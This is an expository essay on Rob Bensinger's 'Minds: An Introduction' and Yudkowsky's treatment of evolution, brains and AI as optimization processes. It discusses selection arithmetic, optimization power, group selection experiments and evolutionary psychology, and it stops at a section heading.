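# Rob Bensinger's "Minds: An Introduction" and the view of evolution, brains and AI as optimizers

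## What the essay says and where it comes from

Rob Bensinger's *Minds: An Introduction* is a short essay that opens the third part of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the book in March 2015. Bensinger asks what people can learn about their own minds from natural selection and artificial intelligence, which also look purposeful but are not human. In the essays that follow, Yudkowsky treats evolution, human intelligence and the AI that people might build as *optimization processes*, meaning anything that reliably produces outcomes that rank high by some standard and would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

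### The book

The book began as several hundred essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 for the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, according to MIRI's launch announcement, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). The essays, known together as “the Sequences”, had no settled reading order. Bensinger, in a release post of the same title, compares their old structure to “a complicated, looping web”, and the ebook was an attempt to put them in a linear order. It has about 600,000 words and contains 333 of the posts in 26 sequences, lettered A to Z and grouped into six books. It also contains five essays from Yudkowsky's personal website, a short preface, and six introductions by Bensinger, one of which is “Minds”.

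Bensinger wrote the argument years after Yudkowsky wrote the posts of Book III, to tie them together. This probably explains any loose fit between the argument and the posts.

MIRI planned from the start to print the six books separately. In December 2018 it released revised print editions of the first two, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, and in *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018) it promised the other four “over the coming months”. In September 2026 MIRI's page for the book still listed only those two in print. Readers of Book III, *The Machine in the Ghost*, still have to use the 2015 edition, as an ebook or an audiobook. A commenter under Bensinger's release post unofficially typeset the whole work and had a single copy printed for about $12.

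### The argument

Bensinger starts from the peculiar abilities of minds, which can form predictions, make plans and revise beliefs. A human mind can also form a picture of itself, reason about its own reasoning and try to bring that reasoning closer to its owner's goals. But the reasoning it is trying to adjust runs on the machinery of a brain, “a lawful thing, a thing of pattern and routine”. People can follow a mental routine all their lives without noticing it. Bensinger calls such a pattern rationality when it serves its owner well.

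The routines are products of evolution, which began with molecules that copied themselves imperfectly. Some of the differences between copies affected how well they copied themselves, and this eventually produced organisms suited to reproducing in surroundings like those of their ancestors. Bensinger holds that this ancestry left people with certain kinds of rationality and irrationality built in.

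Bensinger concludes that people can improve on the machinery they inherited, judged by their own goals, “and not those of your designer, evolution”. The rest of the essay depends on this claim. A trait that helped our ancestors reproduce may still be a nuisance to the person who has it today. Bensinger assumes, without arguing for it, that people ought to side with their own goals against evolution's. That seems fair, since hardly anyone regards leaving the most descendants as the point of thinking clearly. The word “designer” fits less well, because evolution has no intentions. The book's community-edited *Glossary* lists Yudkowsky's nicknames for evolution, which include “blind god” and “idiot god”.

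Bensinger argues that people find it hard to work on their own minds partly because of the vocabulary they use. Seen up close, a brain looks like many other mechanical systems, but the categories people use for their mental lives, such as belief, decision, idea and feeling, look nothing like those they use for physical objects or other organs. Past philosophers took this mismatch as a sign that minds and brains are separate things, a position called dualism. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked dualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) as “the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine”. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on Ryle, he traced the puzzles about mind and body to what he called a category mistake, which is putting a thing under the wrong logical heading. In his well-known example, a visitor sees all the colleges and libraries at Oxford and then asks where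 the university is.

Bensinger agrees that dualism is wrong, but he says that people who gave it up did not necessarily replace it with “a better predictive model” of thought. In practice, people still treat purposes and desires as if they were separate from the rest of science. Someone who talks about “bias” in a scientific tone can make the same kinds of mistakes as someone who talks about spirits if no theory constrains what “bias” means.

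This is the least supported step in the essay. Bensinger's notes cite Ryle and works on AI and global risks, but nothing from psychology or neuroscience, where a reader would look for the missing model. Still, the claim is modest, since it depends only on the point that abandoning a bad explanation is not the same as having a good one.

Bensinger suggests that if people cannot easily see what they are by looking at themselves, they may learn more by using “obviously inhuman processes as a mirror”, namely evolution and AI. This is somewhat odd, because he also thinks that the mystification about minds spreads to anything that looks purposeful, including evolution and AI. The comparison is therefore subject to the same confusion it should help to clear up. He does not address this difficulty directly, but the best answer available to him is probably that mistakes are easier to catch in the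 inhuman cases. If a biologist credits evolution with foresight, colleagues can check the claim against the arithmetic of inheritance. If a programmer credits a hand-written program with understanding, anyone can read the code. People have no comparable way to check what they believe about their own motives.

Bensinger adds that the impression of a ghost is a real event in someone's brain, and that something produces it. If a machine seems haunted, that impression “is itself the hidden work of a machine”. This presumably explains the title of Book III, “The Machine in the Ghost”, which reverses Ryle's phrase “the ghost in the machine”.

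### How Book III carries this out

The third book contains fifty essays in three sequences. A separate essay comes before the first sequence, and another, on Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence), comes after the last. The blurb on the contents page of *The Machine in the Ghost* opens with the question “Why haven't we evolved to be more rational?”

The first twelve essays, grouped under the title “The Simple Math of Evolution”, are about evolution and supply the first of Bensinger's two mirrors. He says they aim to convey how far human beings' hereditary history, present biology and ultimate desires have drifted apart. He warns that this takes more depth than most introductions to evolution for non-biologists provide. Representative titles include “Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)” and “Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers”.

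“Fragile Purposes”, a sequence of ten essays, moves from evolution and human thought to “minds and goal-directed systems at their most general”. This is where the book begins to discuss AI in earnest. According to Bensinger, the sequence also explains Yudkowsky's general approach to philosophy, which draws heavily on his work on AI. According to the blurb, goal-directed systems can “lose their purpose”, and the last essay in the sequence is called “Lost Purposes”.

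More than half of the essays belong to the last sequence, "A Human's Guide to Words", whose twenty-eight pieces deal with how minds form concepts. They seem to have little to do with evolution or AI, and Bensinger presents "Fragile Purposes" as the link between these topics. His remarks on ghosts provide a stronger connection, though he does not spell it out. If everyday words for the mind mislead people, then people need some account of how words and categories work before they can fix the problem.

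### Why AI belongs in a book on rationality

Bensinger explains this with a long quotation from "The Martial Art of Rationality", Yudkowsky's first post for Overcoming Bias, published on November 22, 2006, according to LessWrong's rerun of the post. Yudkowsky says he learned what he understands about rationality while working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can solve problems in any domain. Building such a system would require mastering rationality well enough to make a complete rational thinker "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". A vague idea of good reasoning may satisfy a person who already has a working brain, but nobody could build a thinker from it.

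Yudkowsky then compares building an AI with improving one's own thinking. The AI problem is far more demanding in most ways, but easier in some because the builder starts fresh. A person who wants to think better has to use a large existing machine whose insides they cannot modify. Some of its parts evolved under selection pressures that run directly against the person's declared goals. For example, people decide that they want only the truth, but their brains have built-in support for rationalizing falsehoods. Introspection helps, but the inner eye “sees blurrily, with systematic distortions”. Yudkowsky therefore recommends using the science of the mind to correct one's intuitions, much as a fighter might use knowledge of anatomy to correct a stance.

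Bensinger uses a cautious “I gather” when he reports Yudkowsky's view that it is about as hard to talk about human rationality without saying anything interesting about AI as it is to talk about AI without saying anything interesting about human rationality. The second half of the essay mixes Bensinger's own assertions with his report of Yudkowsky's views. He attributes to Yudkowsky both the forecast that AI will surpass humans in an “intelligence explosion”, a rapid series of self-improvements, and “Friendly AI theory”, the name for research on matching an advanced AI's preferences to those of humans. Bensinger adds that as of 2015 forecasters and AI researchers were still debating these views and had not reached a consensus.

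Bensinger's own claims are more modest. He thinks smarter-than-human AI would probably cause large social upheavals, for better or worse. He also thinks that very little was known about when it might arrive or which safety methods would work, and that people, including experts, are extraordinarily bad at forecasting major events. He considers AI relevant to the book because it is “a source of simple illustrations” of how human thought works, and because long-term technology forecasting is an important application of Bayesian reasoning. Neither reason depends on an intelligence explosion, so a reader could reject that forecast and still accept his argument about minds.

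### Where the word “optimizer” comes from

In his own prose, Bensinger writes of “goal-directed systems” and never describes evolution, brains or AI systems as optimizers. The word “optimized” appears once in his essay, in a quotation from Yudkowsky. The optimizer vocabulary comes from the posts he is introducing, above all Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the third essay of “Fragile Purposes”. Yudkowsky first published it on June 23, 2008, as “Optimization and the Singularity”, and LessWrong reran it under that title. The new title fits Bensinger's remark that Yudkowsky had come to prefer “intelligence explosion” to “singularity”, partly to set his views apart from those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

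In that essay Yudkowsky equates the power of a mind with its ability “to hit small targets in a large search space”. A search space is the full set of possibilities open to a process, such as possible futures in planning or possible designs in invention. The target is small because very few of the possibilities are any good.

His example is a car. Suppose its owner wants to travel, and someone randomly jumbles all its parts, or all its atoms. The result will almost certainly be useless for travel, and getting even a crude wheeled cart would take remarkable luck. Relative to the owner's preferences, then, the car is an extremely improbable object, and an optimization process is the sort of thing that can produce such objects. The car is improbable only if the arrangement is picked at random from all the possible ones, and cars become quite likely when an optimizer is at work.

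Natural selection and human intelligence both count as optimization on this definition, and Yudkowsky uses it to compare them with the brains of other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure. When a cat dies, what it learned is lost. So animal brains had neither the range of natural selection nor its capacity to build on earlier results, until humans began to pass on skills through language and writing.

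Yudkowsky notes that although natural selection favors more efficient replicators and humans have more complicated preferences, neither has a consistent utility function (a single ranking of outcomes by how well they satisfy a fixed set of goals). Calling them optimization processes is therefore “understood to be an approximation”. The label describes the kind of work they do without implying that they do it perfectly, so a badly designed organ or a foolish decision does not refute him.

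Bensinger's idea of goal-directedness and Yudkowsky's idea of optimization overlap but are not equivalent. For Bensinger, a system is goal-directed if it acts as if it had a purpose, while Yudkowsky's idea concerns the results a system gets. Someone who pursues a clear aim and keeps failing is goal-directed but, at least for that aim, a poor optimizer.

The book's glossary attributes something to an optimizer when it seems too complicated to explain usefully without one. This applies to a tree, which evolution produced, and to a well-made dam built by a human or a beaver. Rivers and planets don't need an optimizer to explain them because they follow fairly directly from ordinary physics.

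Yudkowsky has since put more weight on prediction. In LessWrong's *Optimization*, a reference page that he last edited in May 2026, he calls optimization “a viewpoint we take on a process”. This viewpoint is right when assuming that a process aims at a target makes its outcome easy to predict. For example, an ordinary player facing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen or the chess program Stockfish can confidently predict who will win, but can hardly predict the next move. By contrast, we can predict the path of a ball rolling down a complicated mountain by following the slope under it from moment to moment until it gets stuck in a pit, but assuming that it is looking for a fast route to the bottom gives the wrong answer.

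This version helps with a weakness in the car example, which depends entirely on the choice of standard. Any particular heap of scrap is also a very improbable arrangement of parts, and someone could invent a preference that ranks that heap first, but the invented preference would not have helped anyone predict the heap. The drawback is that whether something counts as an optimizer now depends partly on what an observer can work out by other means. No one has yet formally settled what counts as an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, an undated research page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), lists the definition of an optimizing system as an open problem and says that people mostly feel they “know it when they see it”.

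## Natural selection: design without a designer

Natural selection is an awkward case for any definition of an optimizer, because it produces eyes and wings without a mind that could want them. It is also the easiest of the book's three cases to check, because biologists understand the mechanism well enough to estimate its speed and can run it in a laboratory.

### How copying produces design

The imperfect copying that Bensinger describes leads to selection when copies pass on their differences to their offspring and some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more copies then become more common, without anything comparing or choosing among them. In *An Alien God*, which opens the sequence on evolution, Yudkowsky writes that evolution depends on a correlation between how a gene builds organisms and how many copies of it reach the next generation. Although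 mutations are random, this correlation is not, so its effects add up over a few million years even when it is weak.

Because small improvements add up, selection can reach designs that chance alone would almost never produce. A patch of skin that is slightly sensitive to light may help an animal a little. Once nearly every member of the population has the patch, a further change that is useful only to animals with the patch can spread too.

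Yudkowsky worries about readers who accept all this and still expect evolution to make organisms generally helpful. He borrows an example from the biologist George Williams, who remarked that many people believe rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of passers-by. A gene for a better rattle spreads only if it leads to more copies of itself, perhaps because predators keep away from the snake or attack the rattle instead of the head. A gene can also spread by protecting relatives, because they carry some of the same genes, but protecting hikers does not help it spread. In the lecture notes *Levels of Selection* (1997), the biologist Barry Sinervo calculates the genetic effect of an animal dying to save its siblings. Each sibling shares half the animal's genes, so saving two of them breaks even, and saving a first cousin as well produces a net gain.

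Selection also has no foresight. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina and the nerves leave from the front, so the nerves must pass back through the retina, which causes the blind spot. Some other animals have evolved retinas the right way round. An engineer could turn the cells and reroute the nerves in one revision, but a mutation that did only half the job would leave its carrier blind, and selection would work against it even if later mutations could complete a better eye.

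Genes compete separately within each population, with no overall plan, so foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look well designed to escape them. Selection also does nothing where reproduction is not at stake. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A gene that made their deaths painless would not change how many offspring they have, so selection would not spread it.

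### How fast it works

Yudkowsky puts numbers on the process in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Suppose a mutation arises in one member of a population of 100,000, and its carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as everyone else. The advantage, s, is then 0.03. He gives two formulas, citing a textbook by Dan Graur and Wen-Hsiung Li and a 1927 paper by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane:

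chance of spreading to everyone = 2s = 6%

generations needed, if it does spread = 2 ln(N) / s = 768

Here N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

A helpful mutation's chance is only six percent because it starts in a single individual, who may well have no children or fail to pass it on. Suppose the number of children who inherit the mutation follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, where s = 0.03, and let p be the chance that the mutation never dies out. It dies out only if the line of every such child dies out, so 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, p is close to 2s, or 6 percent here.

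A comment under LessWrong's rerun of the post gives a fuller formula, (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), and adds that 2s is a good approximation only if s is small and positive and the population is very large. In this example, the fuller formula gives 5.8%, which is close to the 2s estimate. For a mutation that doubled its carriers' offspring, 2s would give an impossible probability of 200%.

The figure of 768 generations assumes that the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows steadily by 3% per generation. The ratio starts at about 1 to 100,000 and ends at about 100,000 to 1, so its logarithm has to rise by 2 ln(100,000), or about 23, in steps of roughly 0.03. This calculation ignores luck, which matters a great deal while carriers are few, so 768 is only a rough average. Population size makes little difference because the calculation uses its logarithm. A population of 500,000 needs 875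 generations. The size of the advantage matters more. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, the spread takes 2,763 generations.

A mutation that dies out can arise again. Yudkowsky assumes a population of a million and one copying error per 100 million copies of any given letter of DNA, so the same mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. If it has a 6% chance of spreading through the population each time, it will need about seventeen appearances on average. That takes some 1,700 generations, nearly twice as long as the spread itself would take.

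Adaptations with several interdependent parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose that gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B therefore usually can't spread until A is common, which may take a thousand generations, and a third part that depends on B usually can't spread until B is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

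The comparison is fair for a single chain of dependent steps, but it probably makes evolution as a whole look slower than it is, because real populations carry many useful variants at once and sexual reproduction combines them in new ways.

### Measuring the result in bits

In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to score any optimization process, in a post called *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, meaning a ranking of them from best to worst. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative base-two logarithm:

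optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

If a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes that are at least as good instead of counting them. The score then measures how surprising such a good result would be without an optimizer.

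Several readers objected that the formula ignores the work involved. One complained that it leaves out the number of trials. A program that tries all eight outcomes and keeps the best gets the full 3 bits, the same score as one that goes straight to the answer. Another reader pointed out that climbing the only hill in a landscape can earn the same score as finding the highest of many peaks, which seems much harder.

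Yudkowsky answered that these readers wanted to measure effort, while he was measuring only how small a target the process had hit. Effort depends on the searcher, since a problem that defeats one kind of mind may be trivial for another. A later commenter distinguished power, which outsiders can observe without knowing how the search works, from effort, which is roughly the number of rounds times the resources each one uses. Two searches can therefore be equal in power but require very different amounts of effort. The reply seems good, but it limits what we can learn about evolution from the score. When Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid, he means that it needs a huge number of generations, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

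Yudkowsky says that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for an optimizer, but one commenter objected that this depends on what the optimizer would have done. If any optimizer nearby would have achieved at least 100 bits of optimization, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

To apply the score to evolution, we have to choose a ranking of outcomes and a baseline for what would have happened without selection. The obvious ranking is by how many copies a gene leaves. The baseline can be the chance that a mutation with no effect on reproduction spreads to everyone by luck. As s approaches zero, the fuller formula above gives this chance as 1/(2N). In the worked example that is 1 in 200,000, because each of the 100,000 animals has two copies of the gene. So if the 3% mutation spreads to everyone,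 the result scores about 17.6 bits.

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* derives a matching quantity in a different way. It adds up the growth that a population forgoes while a better gene is still spreading, and finds that the total depends only on how rare the gene was at the start, regardless of how strong selection is. The score depends on the baseline, and almost any working gene would score far higher than 17.6 bits if measured against random strings of DNA.

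As with the heap of scrap, the ranking has to be set before the result is known. Otherwise, a useless mutation that spread by luck would also score 17.6 bits. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from part of the evidence, using them to predict the rest, and assuming an optimizer only if the predictions improve by enough to outweigh the complexity the assumption adds.

Evolutionary theory has faced a similar complaint since Darwin. If "fitter" means "leaves more offspring", the claim that the fitter leave more offspring is empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists have too often invited this charge by defining fitness that way. Examples like the rattle suggest how to avoid it. A biologist can predict from the snakes' anatomy and predators which ones should do better, then count their offspring to test the prediction.

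### Wade's beetles

People can easily rank outcomes by what a kind designer would want. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky writes that some biologists before 1966, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, thought predators restrained their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Groups that did this would be less likely to starve and could send out colonists to replace groups that had died out.

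The rabbits spared by restrained foxes also feed the cubs of unrestrained ones. Restraint can spread only if C/B < F_ST, where C is the fitness the restrained animal loses, B is the fitness its neighbors gain, and F_ST is how closely related neighbors are on average. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3% and all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish ones. Both types persist in groups of 25, but the selfish type takes over completely if the groups have 50 members or altruism reduces fitness by 6%.

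The biologist Michael Wade created the missing conditions artificially. In work published in 1976, he kept many separate populations of flour beetles, counted the adults every 37 days, and chose whole populations to found the next round. He favored the largest populations in one treatment and the smallest in another. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large numbers averaged 178 adults and those selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). In control populations, where Wade did not select among groups, numbers fell from over 200 to about 50, evidently because of competition within the groups.

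Yudkowsky writes that the small beetle populations stayed small because the adults “adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae”, not because they lived in peaceful restraint. He argues that anyone who had honestly asked what selection for small groups would produce should have thought of eating the neighbors' young long before thinking of voluntary birth control.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked up the paper that Yudkowsky cites and could not find this result. He read its chart as showing that adults from the small populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, and at about the same rates as adults from the large populations. He also saw nothing about female larvae in particular. He acknowledges that the finding may come from another paper.

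Yudkowsky seems to be right that cannibalism helped, but wrong about which paper showed it and probably about which beetles did the eating. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* cites papers from 1979 and 1980, by Wade and a colleague, for the finding that cannibalism affects the size of these beetle populations, but in that account the larvae eat the eggs. Goldsby and colleagues also report more cannibalism where Wade favored small groups.

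Yudkowsky's moral also needs some softening. Wade's 1976 summary lists changes in fecundity, development time and body weight alongside cannibalism. If beetles in the groups selected for small size laid fewer eggs, that would be close to the restraint that Yudkowsky says did not appear. The experiment does support the claim that selection for small groups favors whatever heritable differences reduce their numbers, pleasant or not.

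In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, one commenter argued that the beetles vindicate group selection because the populations did shrink, and how they shrank does not matter. Group selection does work in the laboratory. Lecture notes from the University of Utah describe it as stronger in flour beetles than the models predict. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by an advocate, reports that a review by Wade's student Charles Goodnight found it effective in every laboratory experiment.

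Most biologists doubt that group selection matters much in the wild. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of quail, explains that it works best when groups are small, closely related and rarely exchange members, and when failing groups die out entirely. Yudkowsky criticizes the early theorists for starting from the outcome they liked and then looking for a mechanism that would produce it, though he does not deny that such selection exists.

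### Does selection maximize anything?

People who describe evolution as an optimizer often say its target is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, thinks this is a mistake. In Sotala's view, selection favors particular traits in particular surroundings, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them. The favored traits can reverse when the surroundings change, so someone who watched only the traits would see no steady target. For example, selection favors bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that make neither in others.

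Some academic work supports this. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reviews four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why the basic theory can be stated without mentioning fitness. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, the philosopher Ciprian Jeler describes a long-running split between philosophers who define selection by differences in fitness and others who define it by the causal effects of traits. Sotala's position is close to the second.

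In the best reply under Sotala's post, a commenter accepts the facts but describes them differently. Animals in a cold place come under selection for long fur, and if they move somewhere warm they come under selection for short fur. But one could equally say that selection favored a single rule, which is to grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, and some animals do follow such a rule. A rule that covered every possible environment in this way would amount to inclusive fitness. Animals do not follow the full rule because it would be far too complicated, and a dragonfly has no room for the brain it would need. Another commenter conceded that calling fitness the objective is “somewhat sloppy shorthand”, but compared the changing traits to the changing tactics of a program whose goal is always to win at Go. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program that gets rewarded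 for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

I think the disagreement is mostly about which description is more useful.

The rule for every environment is always true, but no one can predict anything from it until they specify the environment and work out which traits would spread there. The prediction is then the same on either account. Talking about a target is convenient when those traits are easy to work out, as with fur, but it can mislead people into expecting a steady push in one direction.

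Attempts to find a simple quantity that selection always increases have had little success. One candidate is population size. Desharnais, Dennis and Costantino (1990), in *Genetic analysis of a population of Tribolium. IX*, tested whether selection maximizes it, using flour beetle populations that started with different frequencies of one gene variant, and reported results “contrary to theory”. The decline in Wade's control populations also suggests that selection does not always increase population size.

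Selection also doesn't necessarily favor faster copying when mutations are frequent. Caltech describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with errors. Researchers took twelve pairs in which one program copied itself 1.5 times as fast as the other, and let each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. At high enough rates, the slower program won in all twelve pairs. The researchers believe the slower programs won because mutations did them less damage.

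A gene can even spread while harming the animals that carry it. Sinervo describes a variant in mice called the t-allele. A male with one copy passes it on in 85 to 95% of his sperm, instead of the usual half, but a male with two copies is sterile, so male fertility falls as the variant spreads. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that it should reach a frequency of 0.70, but the observed frequency was 0.36. Sinervo attributes the difference to mice living in small groups, often with only two males, which die out if both males are sterile. Selection among groups therefore keeps the t-allele less common than selection among genes alone would make it, and the resulting frequency is not the best one for either the gene or the group.

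Some biologists still think a precise version of the maximizing idea can be defended. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to link the equations for changing gene frequencies to a mathematical description in which each organism acts as if it were maximizing its inclusive fitness. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the idea that an organism has a goal from the idea that selection has one. He finds the first idea reasonable where an organism's traits all serve a single overall end, but is much more doubtful about the second. On this view, a rabbit can behave as if it were trying to reproduce without evolution trying to do anything. A mouse with the t-allele is harder to describe this way, because one of its genes gains at the expense of the rest.

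## The human mind: built by evolution, with goals of its own

Bensinger advises people to improve their minds according to their own goals, not evolution's. This advice would be of little use to a rabbit, because what a rabbit wants mostly coincides with what spreads its genes. It matters for people only if their goals have diverged from spreading their genes. Yudkowsky argues that they have, and that this results from the way selection builds brains.

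### The taste for sugar

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce in their environments. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who apply the first term to individual organisms and reject the second. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reason, which is that selection cannot “see” an organism in a particular situation and fit its behavior to that situation. An animal therefore executes the routines that worked for its ancestors, even where they no longer work.

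Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them got more of the calories they needed. Yudkowsky imagines 2,763 generations of ancestors who each liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, a number taken from his example of a gene with a 1% advantage. This history produced a sensor on the tongue, connected to circuits that make the eater want similar food again. Nothing in this system represents calories or children. Today the same sensor responds to ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. A person may want chocolate, eat it, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, which is the opposite of the pattern that produced the taste. The wiki page points out that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, an overfed person would begin to find lettuce delicious.

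The anthropologist Donald Symons, in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), argues that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone now, because calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. He treats new environments as natural experiments. His example is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, to whom outsiders had recently introduced tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, for enough to smoke for twelve hours. Heavy smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden benefit from the smoking, though a theorist who expects people to maximize their fitness has to look for one. He thinks the drugs are useful mainly for studying the brain chemistry they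 act on.

### Many drives instead of one

If people had evolved to want only to spread their genes, they might have spread them more successfully. They would lose interest in candy as soon as it became harmful, and would never bother with sex that could not lead to children. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky attributes the absence of such people to the order in which brains acquired their abilities.

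Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No early brain could work out that eating fat in autumn would help the animal survive the winter and mate in spring. Selection favored brains that made fat immediately pleasant, and each animal learned for itself which prey tasted best. Rewards for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex evolved in the same way, and Yudkowsky calls the result “a thousand shards of desire”. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Selection could not rebuild these motives around a single goal, because that would have required changing the whole system in one step, which it cannot do for motives or for organs such as the retina. Human ancestors also lacked the concept they would have needed for such a goal, inclusive genetic fitness,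 which nobody formulated until the twentieth century.

Contraception is his clearest example. The brain rewards sex whether or not it can lead to a child, which worked well enough when it usually could. People can plan, so those who want the pleasure or closeness of sex can now have it without having a child. Symons notes that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and that most of them do so by conscious choice.

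Selection has had little time to catch up with contraception. Condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, according to the AI writer Jacob Cannell, and many premodern peoples knew herbal methods, but 5,000 years is only about 200 human generations. In that time, a new mutation with a 3% advantage would spread from one carrier to about 370, whatever the population size. Selection could work faster on differences that already exist, for example if some people are genetically more inclined than others to want children for their own sake.

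Yudkowsky and Symons disagree about whether evolution could have produced a pure gene-spreader. Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in principle, if the creature is born with a library of knowledge about what leads to reproduction. Symons, following Cosmides and Tooby, says that a brain cannot be a general fitness maximizer even in theory, and compares the idea to a chess program that contains only the rule "win". Their views are closer than they seem, because the library would supply the knowledge that the chess program lacks. But the library doesn't answer Symons's point that selection can only build mechanisms that respond to detectable features of the world, and that no feature of an apple or a stranger reliably indicates its effect on inclusive fitness.

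### The grief study

It is hard to test whether a feeling is an old adaptation or an unconscious calculation. In *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, Yudkowsky describes a 1989 study by Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang that he thinks succeeded. The researchers asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident, and to say which death a parent would grieve more. From the answers they calculated a grief score for each of ten ages between one day and fifty years. The scores rose until just before adolescence and then declined.

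They compared this curve with reproductive value, roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. It rises during childhood because a newborn may die before having any children, and it falls later as the fertile years run out. The grief scores had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match) with reproductive value in modern Canada, and 0.92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of Africa.

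Yudkowsky argues that if parents were tracking reproductive value, even unconsciously, their grief should have followed the Canadian figures. Their grief fitted conditions more like those of their ancestors, so he concludes that it is an adaptation that still operates as it did in those conditions. Parents love their children for the children's own sake, and shared genes explain only why that love exists.

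The 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky gives the sample as 221 people, while a reader of the paper reported 436, so the smaller figure may describe a subgroup. The correlation compares two curves at ten ages, so neither sample size determines its precision. If the ten ages were independent observations, the usual 95% intervals would overlap widely, running from about 0.69 to 0.98 for the !Kung correlation and from 0.02 to 0.91 for the Canadian one. But the ages are not independent, since a child of ten is much like a child of thirteen on both measures, and two smooth curves that rise and then fall will often correlate strongly whatever produced them.

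Other readers doubted that the !Kung are a good stand-in for people's ancestors, since cattle farmers had pushed them off more fertile land and their way of life had changed. The researchers compared grief with data from only one hunter-gatherer people. They also measured imagined grief, though Yudkowsky fairly replies that the thought of losing a child makes a parent protective beforehand, so selection could act on imagined grief.

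His conclusion about motives goes beyond what the curves show. One commenter objected that the result rules out an up-to-date calculation of reproductive value but doesn't show that parents care only for the child's own sake. Another suggested that Canadians might be unconsciously miscalculating reproductive value, using a method suited to foragers. The curve would look the same whether parents were doing this or caring only for the child's own sake. The second commenter proposed comparing how parents treat adopted and biological children, which would give more evidence about whether parents respond to kinship itself.

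Later work supports the broader idea that grief follows genetic interests. *Psychobiological and Evolutionary Perspectives on Coping and Health Characteristics Following Loss*, a study of twins, reports that Crawford's team found grief more closely related to reproductive value than to age. That is a weak test, because a straight-line relation with age cannot match a curve that rises and then falls. In *When a Child Dies*, Littlefield and Rushton (1986) used ratings by 263 parents who had actually lost a child. According to the twin study, they found more grief for children whom parents saw as resembling their own side of the family. Andrews, Altman and colleagues (2021) found that as people grow older, they dwell less on the causes of losing their own children and more on the causes of losing other young relatives. None of these findings bears on the contrast between modern and ancestral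 conditions that made the 1989 study interesting.

### What follows for thinking clearly

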